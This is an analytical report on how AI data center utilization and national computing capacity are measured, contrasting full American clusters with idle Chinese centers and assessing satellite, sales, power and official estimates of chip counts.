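Companies rarely publish records of how their chips are used, so outsiders rely on usage figures from officials and journalists, rental prices for chips, and counts of the text that AI services process. Up to late 2026, these sources mostly indicate that American AI data centers are full and many Chinese ones are idle. If the figures were reliable, they would show how much computing capacity ordinary building leaves idle.

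### What utilization measures

Data center operators calculate utilization at several levels, each with its own denominator.

| Level | What the figure counts | What a high figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leased space | Rentable space or power under contract | Whether the tenant has installed anything |
| Filled racks | Racks that hold equipment with power | Whether the equipment has work to do |
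| Allocated chips | Chips reserved for a customer or a job | Whether the chips are running |
| Active hours | Hours in which a chip is running something | How close it comes to its full speed |
| Useful operations | Arithmetic that advances the job, as a share of the chip's maximum | What the job is for |

The utilization rates at each level multiply. Suppose tenants lease 90% of a building, fill 80% of the racks they lease, allocate 70% of the chips in those racks and run the allocated chips around the clock at 40% of their maximum speed. The building then delivers about 20% of its maximum computing output (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4). Its owner could report 90% utilization and a critic could report 20%, and both figures would be accurate.

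Utilization figures for Colossus 1, a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, differ widely depending on what is measured. Elon Musk's company xAI, which merged with SpaceX in early 2026, built the cluster for its chatbot Grok. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, it has over 220,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) and 300 megawatts of power, and Anthropic leased all of it in May 2026. Its utilization was therefore 100% as a share of capacity leased. Measured by useful operations, utilization was about 11% while xAI was using the cluster, compared with 40% at rival laboratories. The 11% figure comes from the technology publication The Information, as cited in *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* on the Croatian news site Bug.hr, and it may describe several linked sites rather than Colossus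 1 alone.

Bug.hr also reports Bloomberg's explanation for the poor performance. xAI had tried to join Colossus 1 to two other sites more than ten miles away, and delays on an outdated network slowed the combined cluster. Colossus 1 also contained several generations of Nvidia chips, so the faster ones had to wait for the slower ones.

At 11% utilization, 220,000 chips do as much useful work as 60,500 chips at 40% (220,000 × 0.11 ÷ 0.40). An observer who knew exactly what xAI had trained, and who assumed normal utilization, would wrongly conclude that about 160,000 chips had been doing something else. The shortfall came from time the chips spent waiting.

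### The American shortage

Anthropic needed Colossus 1 because customer demand exceeded its own capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026 and was on track for eightyfold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Before the lease, Anthropic had begun to ration its service. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes a rule under which use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, when Europeans and Americans are both at work, counted more heavily against subscribers' limits. Anthropic wanted to move some of that use to hours when it had spare capacity. Even a company that is short of chips therefore has idle ones at night, and its average utilization over a whole day can be well below 100%.

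xAI had the opposite problem. Downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, Bug.hr reports, and the company was moving its training to newer clusters. It also agreed to rent capacity to Google. This is the best-documented American case of surplus AI capacity, and it ended as soon as the owner found tenants. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg, puts Anthropic's rent at $1.25 billion a month. Spread over 220,000 chips and the 730 hours of an average month, that is about $7.80 per chip-hour, more than twice the market rent of an H100 at the time. The contract may cover more than the chips themselves, but Anthropic probably also paid a premium to get so many at once.

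Market rents cover more of the industry than a single contract can. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives figures from Silicon Data, which tracks GPU rents. An H100 cost just under $2 an hour to rent in January 2026 and close to $3 by early August. The rent for the newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, from Asianet Newsable, cites Ornn Data figures showing that rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200 between January and late October.

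The rise was uneven. In the first quarter, rents for the H100 and B200 dropped to about 23% below their January level, as iXBT reports in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). The recovery began in April and May. H200 rents jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter and then climbed again. An observer who judged demand by rents would have seen a weakening market in March and a severe shortage by October.

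The level of rents is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% more. Comparing that transaction price with Silicon Data's August figure would suggest that H100 rents had fallen. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports a B200 price of $9.52 an hour at the end of November. That is nearly double Silicon Data's January price, although the two series may not be comparable.

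Ornn's data also show higher rents for the A100, a six-year-old chip. This supports the longer estimates of how many years a chip remains worth running, at least while the shortage lasts. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that published the comparison, invests in AI companies and has an interest in that conclusion.

High rents are good evidence that customers are competing for chips, but weaker evidence of how much commercial demand there is. Shortages of hardware, buildings and electricity also push rents up, and a secret government customer would too. Data centers can also be fully used without being profitable. While rents climbed in October, shares in AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius fell sharply because investors doubted that companies with so much debt could earn an adequate return.

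An observer who took the American market of 2026 as normal would find almost any idle AI data center elsewhere suspicious, and China has had many of them.

### Where the reports of idle Chinese data centers come from

Chinese journalists found the problem before foreign ones did. In September 2024, Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) summarized Chinese media investigations, which had found that builders had installed too much capacity, lacked the skills for complex AI work and overestimated demand. A month later, The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cited the State Information Centre, a Chinese government research body, which put the use of privately held servers at less than 5%. That figure covers central processing units, the general-purpose chips in ordinary servers, and not AI chips.

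The most widely repeated estimate is that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. Caiwei Chen reported it in English in a March 2025 article for MIT Technology Review, which AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarizes. Chen took the number from two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. Her own evidence came from interviews with contractors, project managers and an executive at a GPU server company, who could describe the sites they knew but not the whole country. The figure is an upper limit, and her article gave no sample or definition for it, so "unused" might mean empty racks, chips with no customer or chips running no jobs.

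In July 2025, Malay Mail (2025) carried a Reuters investigation in which four unnamed sources estimated utilization at 20–30%. This is the same claim stated differently, since it leaves 70–80% unused. The sources may have been repeating a number already in circulation, so their estimate does not clearly count as independent confirmation.

Reuters had firmer evidence from government procurement documents. State investment in computing centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, and another 12.4 billion followed in the first part of 2025, most of it in the far-western region of Xinjiang. Project cancellations also rose, from 11 in 2023 to more than 100 in the eighteen months before the report. The documents don't show how much the finished centers were used. The sums are also fairly small (24.7 billion yuan was about $3.4 billion), so either the local boom was modest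 or the documents missed much of it.

The 20–30% range reappeared in August 2026 in *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in The Strategist from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a research organization. The article applied the range only to "some western data centres" in China, as the low end of their utilization. The estimate had originally covered new computing resources across the country, and there is no sign that anyone took a new measurement in between.

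The general complaint has better support than the number. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025) wrote in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* that the use of AI computing facilities varied widely and that those built by local governments and state companies were less useful than they should be. The academy is affiliated with the industry ministry, which promotes these facilities, so it had little reason to exaggerate their problems. *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, warned that some local centers might never recover their costs.

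### Why the centers stood idle

Many of the centers are far from their customers. In 2022 the central government started a program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to move computing west, which saves money on electricity. Global Times, a state newspaper, reports that a computing center in Inner Mongolia pays about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price around Beijing or Shanghai. But most users live in the east, and western sites often lack the fiber-optic cable to move large volumes of data quickly. The government wanted a delay of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, but a project manager told Reuters that many western facilities still missed that target.

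Distance became more of a handicap as work shifted from training models to running them for users. Training can take weeks, so a delay of a few milliseconds between the data center and its owner makes little difference, but running a finished model for users requires fast answers. The China Telecom Research Institute expects running models to make up 80% of China's computing market by 2029, according to Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). A remote center built for training would lose its main advantage in such a market.

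The local centers were also not well suited to training. According to the academy's report, developing a large general-purpose model requires a cluster of about ten thousand high-end chips with at least an exaflop of capacity. A center with a tenth of that is enough to adjust a small model or run a finished one. According to etnet's summary of the *Study Times* article, *學習時報：算力供給要避免「一哄而上」* (2026), local companies often bought cheaper chips that could not keep up as models grew, and adapting software to those chips was difficult and expensive. Some centers combined Nvidia chips with Chinese ones such as Huawei's Ascend, which made it harder to pool them.

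Poorly run data centers waste capacity even when their hardware is good. In UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%*, a Taiwanese news report, the academy's Wang Yue attributes large differences in output between similar clusters to how operators divide up jobs, manage network traffic, recover from faults and share machines among users. The Strategist adds that remote sites had trouble hiring skilled staff.

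The Strategist describes provincial governments competing for investment with subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks, hoping to raise economic output and earn political credit. Shaanxi built 22 large data centers because it hoped to become a hub in the national program, which had not selected it. A project manager at a server supplier told Reuters that investors and local governments paid little attention to the market because they assumed that public bodies and state companies would buy the computing. *Study Times* describes localities scrambling for an "admission ticket" by securing land and resources first and looking for customers later.

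Energy policy gives China a reason to build data centers that is separate from AI demand. Some regions have more solar and wind power than the grid can use. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, shows that the largest data center clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions that waste the most renewable power. He interprets the 2026 energy plan as an attempt to use computing to absorb the excess. On that reading, a half-empty data center next to a wind farm may still serve the planners' purpose, or at least have been meant to, and AI demand would not explain why it was built.

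The Chinese government has tried to stop the overbuilding. In 2025 the state planning agency began a national assessment, barred local governments from small computing projects and prepared to require new projects to have a signed purchase agreement and meet a minimum utilization rate. The government also planned a national cloud service to sell the spare capacity, with common technical standards by 2028. During an October 2026 visit to Ulanqab, a computing hub in Inner Mongolia, President Xi Jinping was still warning officials against blind competition.

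These efforts count against a hidden purpose for the surplus as a whole, since a government secretly using the centers would have little reason to sell their capacity. A ministry could still have taken over a few sites. But many idle centers would be poorly suited to a large secret training run, because their chips are slow, of mixed types and scattered among sites with weak connections. They would be more useful for running finished models, for example to analyze surveillance images. The centers' total idle capacity therefore exaggerates the threat of a hidden training program, although a few well-equipped sites could matter more than their share of that total suggests.

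China's local building boom is a documented case of civilian overbuilding, and Chinese newspapers discuss the reasons for it openly.

### The official figure of 71.4%

An official statistic seems to show much heavier use than these reports do. At a press conference on July 20, 2026, China's industry ministry announced that the country's AI computing capacity had grown 177% in a year and that the overall rate for its computing facilities was 71.4% at the end of June (周 and 唐, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, state news agency Xinhua).

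Taken together, the two numbers allow a test of the claim that most new capacity is idle. Suppose that 71.4% is the share of AI capacity in use and that operators retired nothing during the year. Growth of 177% means that capacity multiplied by 2.77, so the older part is 1 ÷ 2.77, or 36.1% of the total, and the new part is 63.9%. The new part's utilization is lowest if the older part is fully used. In that case it is:

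(0.714 − 0.361) ÷ 0.639 = 0.55

At least 55% of the new capacity would then be in use, so the official statistic would refute the claim that 80% of it was idle. If only 20% of the new capacity were in use, the national rate could not exceed 49%, even with every older chip running.

The calculation fails because the ministry's figure, 上架率 in Chinese, is the share of racks with equipment in them. The Korea Times translates the term as "rack occupancy", but an English article in Global Times calls it the "overall utilization rate", which suggests that the machines are working. A rack full of switched-off servers would normally count as occupied, so the ministry and Reuters' sources could both be right. If 71.4% of racks were full and the machines in them were busy 25% of the time, only about 18% of the potential capacity would be in use.

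An empty rack has no chips to divert to a hidden program. A government could run such a program on idle chips without changing the occupancy rate, because the racks holding them were already full.

The rate also covers all computing facilities, including ordinary servers, while the 177% growth applies only to AI capacity. If AI machines occupied a tenth of the country's racks, the overall rate could be 71.4% with every AI rack empty and the other racks 79% full. The overall rate sets a lower limit on the use of AI racks only if they make up more than 28.6% of all racks. The ministry's announcement does not give their share of racks, which is probably well below their share of computing power because AI chips do far more arithmetic per rack than ordinary servers.

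Some of the reported growth may reflect better counting, since the ministry has been setting up a national system to monitor computing facilities, which could add older sites to the total for the first time. The calculation also treats everything installed by June 2025 as old, although the reports of 80% idle capacity date from early 2025 or before. Even if the result were sound, it would show that newer data centers were busier without showing whether the earlier ones had found customers.

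Assuming that operators retired no machines does not overstate the minimum utilization of the new capacity. If they had scrapped half of the older capacity, the new capacity would make up more of the total, and its minimum utilization would rise from 55% to 65%.

Reports that look contradictory can also both be true if utilization differs by region. Western China has 32.6% of the country's AI capacity, according to iFeng's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). Suppose again that 71.4% measured the use of AI capacity. Every western data center could then run at 25%, and the national average would still reach 71.4% if the rest of the country ran at about 94%. ASPI's claim covers only some western sites, so a national utilization rate of 71.4% would not contradict it. The academy's figures show that rack occupancy varies widely, with only seven provinces above 75%.

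State media have reported individual successes. The Global Times article describes a center in the mountain town of Lichuan, in central China, with utilization above 80%. The center's capacity is about 150 petaflops, less than 0.01% of the national total, so this example shows only that a remote center can find users.

### Token counts

AI services process text and other data in small units called tokens, and the number of tokens seems to be a direct measure of how much people ask AI to do. China's National Data Administration put daily use at more than 140 trillion tokens by the end of March 2026, over 1,000 times the level at the start of 2024. A spokesperson for the statistics bureau said it had reached "several hundred trillion" by July, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. The China Telecom Research Institute expects about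 100 quadrillion tokens for the whole year, an average of 274 trillion a day.

Growth on that scale makes it hard to believe that China's AI capacity is mostly idle for lack of interest. But tokens do not convert into computing at a fixed rate. A common approximation is that a model performs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of the internal values (parameters) it uses to process a token. The capacity needed is then:

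2 × (parameters used per token) × (tokens per second) ÷ (share of the chips' maximum speed achieved)

The March figure of 140 trillion tokens a day is about 1.6 billion a second. The table below gives the capacity needed for two illustrative model sizes, using the two efficiencies reported for Colossus and its rivals.

| Parameters used per token | Capacity needed at 40% efficiency | Capacity needed at 11% efficiency |
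|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 81 EFLOPS | 295 EFLOPS |
| 100 billion | 810 EFLOPS | 2,946 EFLOPS |

China reported 2,185 EFLOPS of AI capacity in June, so the same number of tokens could require 4% of that capacity or more than all of it. The calculation leaves out training new models and assumes that demand is even throughout the day, although Anthropic's peak hours show that it isn't. Training and uneven demand would both raise the required capacity by amounts that outsiders don't know.

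Token counts also depend on price and on how developers design their products. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering warned in 2026 against judging token use by volume and noted that falling costs had encouraged more use. A program that works through a task in many steps can use far more tokens than a chatbot that answers the same request at once. If a company switches from chatbots to such programs, its declared demand can grow many times over even if it gains no customers.

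### Surplus and shortage at the same time

By late 2026, many people in the Chinese industry described surplus and shortage as parts of one problem. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in November that the market suffered from a mismatch of resources, according to the Russian news agency PRIME's *Китайский рынок вычислительных мощностей сталкивается со структурным дисбалансом* (2026). Zheng Zheng, a deputy general manager at a Shanghai network company, told Yicai that the available chips were often the wrong type, or were free at the wrong time or in the wrong place. A manager at Tencent's financial cloud business said demand was growing three times as fast as supply, but his company sells computing services, so the ratio warrants some caution.

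*Study Times* also distinguishes by type of equipment, describing a risk of surplus in older data centers with low-power racks while large internet companies run their advanced chips at full load. One reason, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis in *The Korea Times*, is that older buildings often cannot hold AI servers and are expensive to refit. High vacancy in these buildings is therefore weak evidence about the supply of AI chips.

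Chinese rents suggest a shortage of good chips. In September 2026, the highest rent for an H100 server around Shanghai was 85,000 yuan a month, and prices for all existing Nvidia hardware had risen, according to SMM's market report *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. If the server has the usual eight chips, that is about $2.10 per chip-hour, less than the $2.74 paid for an H100 outside China a month later. However, subsidies make such comparisons unreliable. For example, a university in northwestern China charged 1.2 yuan an hour for a consumer chip that a commercial platform rented out for 1.92.

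Ma goes further and argues that China invests too little in data centers, at least compared with the United States. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American hyperscalers outspend the four largest Chinese companies by roughly eight to one. China could still have idle data centers if officials put much of the money in the wrong places, but low total spending weakens the idea that the country as a whole has built more AI capacity than its economy could use.

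As one explanation for the gap, Ma suggests that Chinese technology companies rely heavily on state-backed data centers and so have less need to build their own. This would weaken the mismatch inference, because an observer who estimated commercial demand from the companies' own facilities would treat the state's data centers as excess even though ordinary businesses used some of their capacity. Correcting the mistake would require records of which customers rent capacity in which data centers.

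The Chinese government may soon have much of that information. Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said in July 2026 that 70% of the country's computing resources were already in a single database, which the National Data Administration can use to monitor the operating status of computing centers in real time. Foreign observers have the occupancy rate, which combines data from AI clusters and ordinary servers, at both busy and idle sites.

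## Physical counts of chips, power and buildings

Foreign observers can estimate a country's computing capacity without relying on what its government publishes. They can photograph data centers from orbit, estimate how much power the machines inside can draw and work out how many chips that power would run. They can also add up the chips that manufacturers have sold. Either method measures capacity, the first premise of the mismatch inference, without assuming anything about what the country needs.

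### From a satellite image to a number of chips

The most detailed public count is the Frontier Data Centers Hub, a database that Epoch AI opened in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers get from a picture to a quantity of computing:

1. They find a site through announcements, news reports, permits or the images themselves. From above, a data center can look like a warehouse, but it has fan-topped cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.
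2. They count the cooling units and measure the fans. Chips turn their electricity into heat, so the cooling has to match the power. A statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products estimates how much heat each unit can remove.
3. They convert cooling into the power available to the computers, called IT power: (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies.
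4. They divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. The result is the number of chips.
5. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's maximum speed and express the total in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same maximum speed.

The method worked well on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model uses these details to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit document, converts to almost exactly the same figure.

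The last two steps depend on the type of chip, which satellite images can't show. Suppose a building has 200 megawatts of IT power, and that servers and networks raise the power needed to 1.74 times what the chips alone draw, a factor Epoch AI often uses. If the chips draw 1,000 watts each and are 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the building holds about 115,000 of them, or 287,000 H100-equivalents. If they are an older type that draws 700 watts and matches the H100, the building holds about 164,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI usually has to infer the type from what the company was buying three months earlier.

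Epoch AI warns that actual cooling capacity may be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, because the same unit removes different amounts of heat depending on how its owner runs it. Errors were smaller where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, with the model's predictions between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI expects a power estimate to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, since Epoch AI had tuned it on the same reference data.

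The researchers make larger errors when they misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, but it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium chips. Estimating power from cooling equipment can therefore fail on an ordinary commercial design, even when no one is trying to hide anything.

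Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data center, their type or the power they consume. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study, summarizes their argument and concedes that images can't show the chips inside a building. It defends imagery as an independent check on construction and a source of broad capacity estimates. In both of its cases, a data center in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the study found discrepancies between company announcements and the state of the site. It covers only very large facilities, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities and have no distinctive outline.

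Incomplete coverage is another source of error. Epoch AI's hub began with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By November 6, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 45%, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 78%. An observer who found a million H100-equivalents at the tracked sites would therefore estimate a total of 2.2 million, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.3 million. Most of the hub's sites are in the United States, so its coverage of any other country could be quite different.

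### Counting the chips that companies sell

The 45% figure depends on the other method, because Epoch AI calculates it by comparing the tracked sites with worldwide chip sales. Few manufacturers publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data estimates Nvidia's chip sales by splitting the company's AI hardware revenue among chip models, based on its comments to investors, and dividing each model's revenue by an estimated price.

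Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave sales totals that can be used to test Epoch AI's model. He said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. The model's accuracy is good for Nvidia, which is the best-documented company in the industry.

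The estimate for Amazon was much worse. Epoch AI first calculated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then disclosed that it had about 1.4 million. Epoch AI had started from two large sites in Indiana and Mississippi, where satellite images and company statements suggested about a million chips. That count may well have been right, but Epoch AI then had to guess what share of Amazon's chips the two sites held, and it guessed too low. Anyone who estimates a national total from visible sites has to make the same kind of guess.

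Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, relies on other analysts, whose figures differ by a factor of four. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's main AI chips and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave 200,000, which may cover only chips with an entirely Chinese supply chain. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, which it converts to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. This range is much narrower than the spread of the analysts' figures because Epoch AI judged SemiAnalysis the most reliable and set aside the lowest figure.

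Companies' accounts don't record smuggled chips as sales to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. At the upper end, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing capacity. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives a median of 452,000. Its estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when news broke of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

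### China's totals

Chinese agencies publish national figures in operations per second. The National Data Administration put AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops (1,590 EFLOPS) at the end of 2025, according to Global Times (2026). The industry ministry's figure for June 2026 was 2,185 EFLOPS. Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* reports that an official of a state research center told a conference in Hunan the total had reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September.

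These figures do not form a consistent series. The director of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2.4 million petaflops for the end of June, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), 10% more than the ministry's number for the same date. The September figure was 146% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. Capacity would then have had to grow by half in three months to reach 1,590 EFLOPS by December, and by only 37% in the following six months. Builders may have completed many projects at the end of the year, but more likely the agencies count different things.

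Private firms count power instead. SemiAnalysis has tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities individually and found that builders have delivered over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity, 聯合新聞網 reports. That is second to the United States, which SemiAnalysis expects to have about 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the energy consultancy Rystad, puts China's capacity at 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecasts 40 by the end of 2026.

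| Who counted | Date | China's total |
|---|---|---|
| National Data Administration | End of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS |
| Industry ministry | End of June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS |
| National Institute of Data Development | End of June 2026 | 2,400 EFLOPS |
| State research center | End of September 2026 | 2,592 EFLOPS |
| SemiAnalysis | 2026 | Over 24 gigawatts |
| Rystad | End of 2025 | 32 gigawatts |

The two power figures may differ partly because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* counts the power that reaches the computers. A whole facility, with its cooling and lighting, typically needs about 1.3 times as much, so 24 gigawatts for computers would mean about 31 gigawatts for whole facilities. If Rystad counts whole facilities, the two firms' figures could nearly agree, although they are for different dates.

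### Why the totals do not convert into each other

An official total in EFLOPS doesn't convert to a fixed number of chips, because a chip's speed depends on the precision of its calculations. Chips process 8-bit numbers roughly twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Xinhua's summary of the National Data Administration's report labels the 1,590 EFLOPS as 16-bit operations, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines H100-equivalents by 8-bit operations. Dividing the 16-bit total by an H100's 8-bit speed would therefore understate China's capacity by about half.

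| Official total | H100s, if it counts 16-bit operations | H100s, if it counts 8-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| 2,185 EFLOPS | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
| 2,592 EFLOPS | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |

Chips with the same arithmetic speed, even when measured at the right precision, can differ in usefulness. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy American export rules. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but the H20 has a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running finished models. China also has nearly 200,000 A100s from before the first export controls, and ChinaTalk's total does not subtract chips that have since burned out. The official statistics do not show how many old chips they include.

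Converting gigawatts into chips is harder still. At about 130 megawatts for every 100,000 H100s, 24 gigawatts would power 18.5 million H100s, seven times as many as the largest official total implies. Two corrections remove most of the discrepancy. First, many of China's data centers run ordinary software, and Selvaraju and colleagues attribute only 39% of capacity to AI and other high-performance computing. Second, according to a Goldman Sachs report cited by 聯合新聞網, Chinese chips deliver 10–30% of the computing that imported chips do for the same power, and they should make up more than half of the AI chips shipped in China in 2026.

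| Assumption about the 24 gigawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All of it runs H100s | 18.5 million |
| 39% is for AI, all on H100s | 7.2 million |
| 39% is for AI, on chips with 30% of the H100's output per watt | 2.2 million |
| 39% is for AI, on chips with 10% of the H100's output per watt | 0.7 million |

China has a mixture of chips, so the true figure should lie between the highest and lowest figures in the last three rows, which differ tenfold. The calculation also overstates the power available to AI chips, because it counts all of an AI data center's power. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that a 400-megawatt site has about 312 megawatts left for AI chips after cooling, networks, storage and general-purpose processors.

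The official totals fall within this range, but so would almost any other plausible number. An observer therefore could not use the power figures to detect that a government had understated its computing capacity by half.

Estimating the computing capacity of even a well-studied site requires several of these guesses. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with 221 megawatts of IT power and an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI infers that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C. If they were H100s, the same power would support about 170,000. Huawei has not published the 910C's speed at 8-bit precision, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed.

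### Chips without power and halls without chips

A data center becomes useful in stages. Builders finish a hall, the grid or a private plant supplies electricity, owners install chips, and engineers get the chips to work together. Counts of buildings, power and chips measure different stages, which can be far apart when construction is fast.

Chips may arrive before data centers are ready to run them. Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and deployment, which matters when sales are growing. Amazon said it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which could mean that they were delivered or that they were operating, though it also said customers had reserved all of them. Epoch AI estimates that about 650,000 of these chips arrived in the second half of 2025. If half of those came in the final quarter and the one-quarter delay applied, about 325,000 chips, or 23% of the 1.4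 million, would have been in warehouses or unfinished halls at the end of the year.

A shortage of power can cause the same delay. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to start up Colossus 2 in Memphis, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Partly because the turbines looked connected, Epoch AI judged that 110,000 chips were running. An observer who examined only the Tennessee side would have seen a data center with too little electricity.

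In China, data center buildings are often finished before there are chips to fill them. Goldman Sachs reported in July 2026 that customers were moving into new data center space more slowly than expected, partly because both imported and Chinese chips were in short supply. VNET, a large Chinese data center operator, had 1,007 megawatts of wholesale capacity in service at the end of June, of which customers were using 744 megawatts (VNET (2026)). VNET did not explain in its results why the rest was unused, and new tenants normally take months to fill a hall. The unused 263 megawatts could power about 200,000 H100s, so an analyst who estimated chips by counting the cooling units on VNET's roofs in satellite images could easily overcount by that many.

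Some data-center halls in China may be empty because tenants with plenty of customers cannot get hardware. This possibility weakens the simplest explanation for the country's low occupancy figures, which is that builders misjudged demand.

Chips that have power may still be of limited use. Nvidia would not repair smuggled chips, so ChinaTalk is unsure how many of them can work in large clusters. Servers with Huawei's chips produce between a sixth and a third as many tokens a day as those with Nvidia's H800, by Goldman Sachs' figures. The size of each site also matters for training. China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of June, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026). Interfax reports the same number for the end of September, although the official national total grew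 by 407 EFLOPS in those three months, equivalent to about 410,000 H100s. Either the new chips all went to smaller sites and existing large ones, or nobody had updated the count.

### Whose demand should a data center serve?

Many data centers do not belong to just one country, although the mismatch inference assumes that each does. ChinaTalk's largest uncertainty about remote computing concerns a cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia, where the American company Oracle rents chips to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

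Counting chips by location would show Malaysia with far more AI capacity than its population could explain, and an observer might suspect the Malaysian government of running a hidden program. If chips were counted by ownership, the same ones would count toward an American surplus or shortage. Only counting by use would link them to the demand they serve, which comes from ByteDance's customers.

China's share of the world's computing varies widely with the rule:

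| What the count includes | China's share |
|---|---|
| AI chips that Chinese companies own, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Just over 5% |
| AI chips that have ended up in China since 2022 (Epoch AI) | About 10% |
| AI chips that Chinese users can reach, at home or abroad (ChinaTalk) | About 14% |
| Computing capacity in general (Wu Hequan) | 21% |

The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The location figure comes from customs records summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Global Times reports that Wu, the academician who warned against judging token use by volume, gave his estimate at a conference in 2026. The four counts also cover different chips and dates, so differences in the rule do not explain the whole spread. Estimates for the United States differ too, at 72% in Epoch AI's customs data and 46% in Wu's comparison.

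*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often data centers in one country are controlled by companies from another. It uses public information on 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in existing and planned investment. American companies operate 18% of the projects, or 48% by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share by value is 56%. Chinese companies operate 5% by value.

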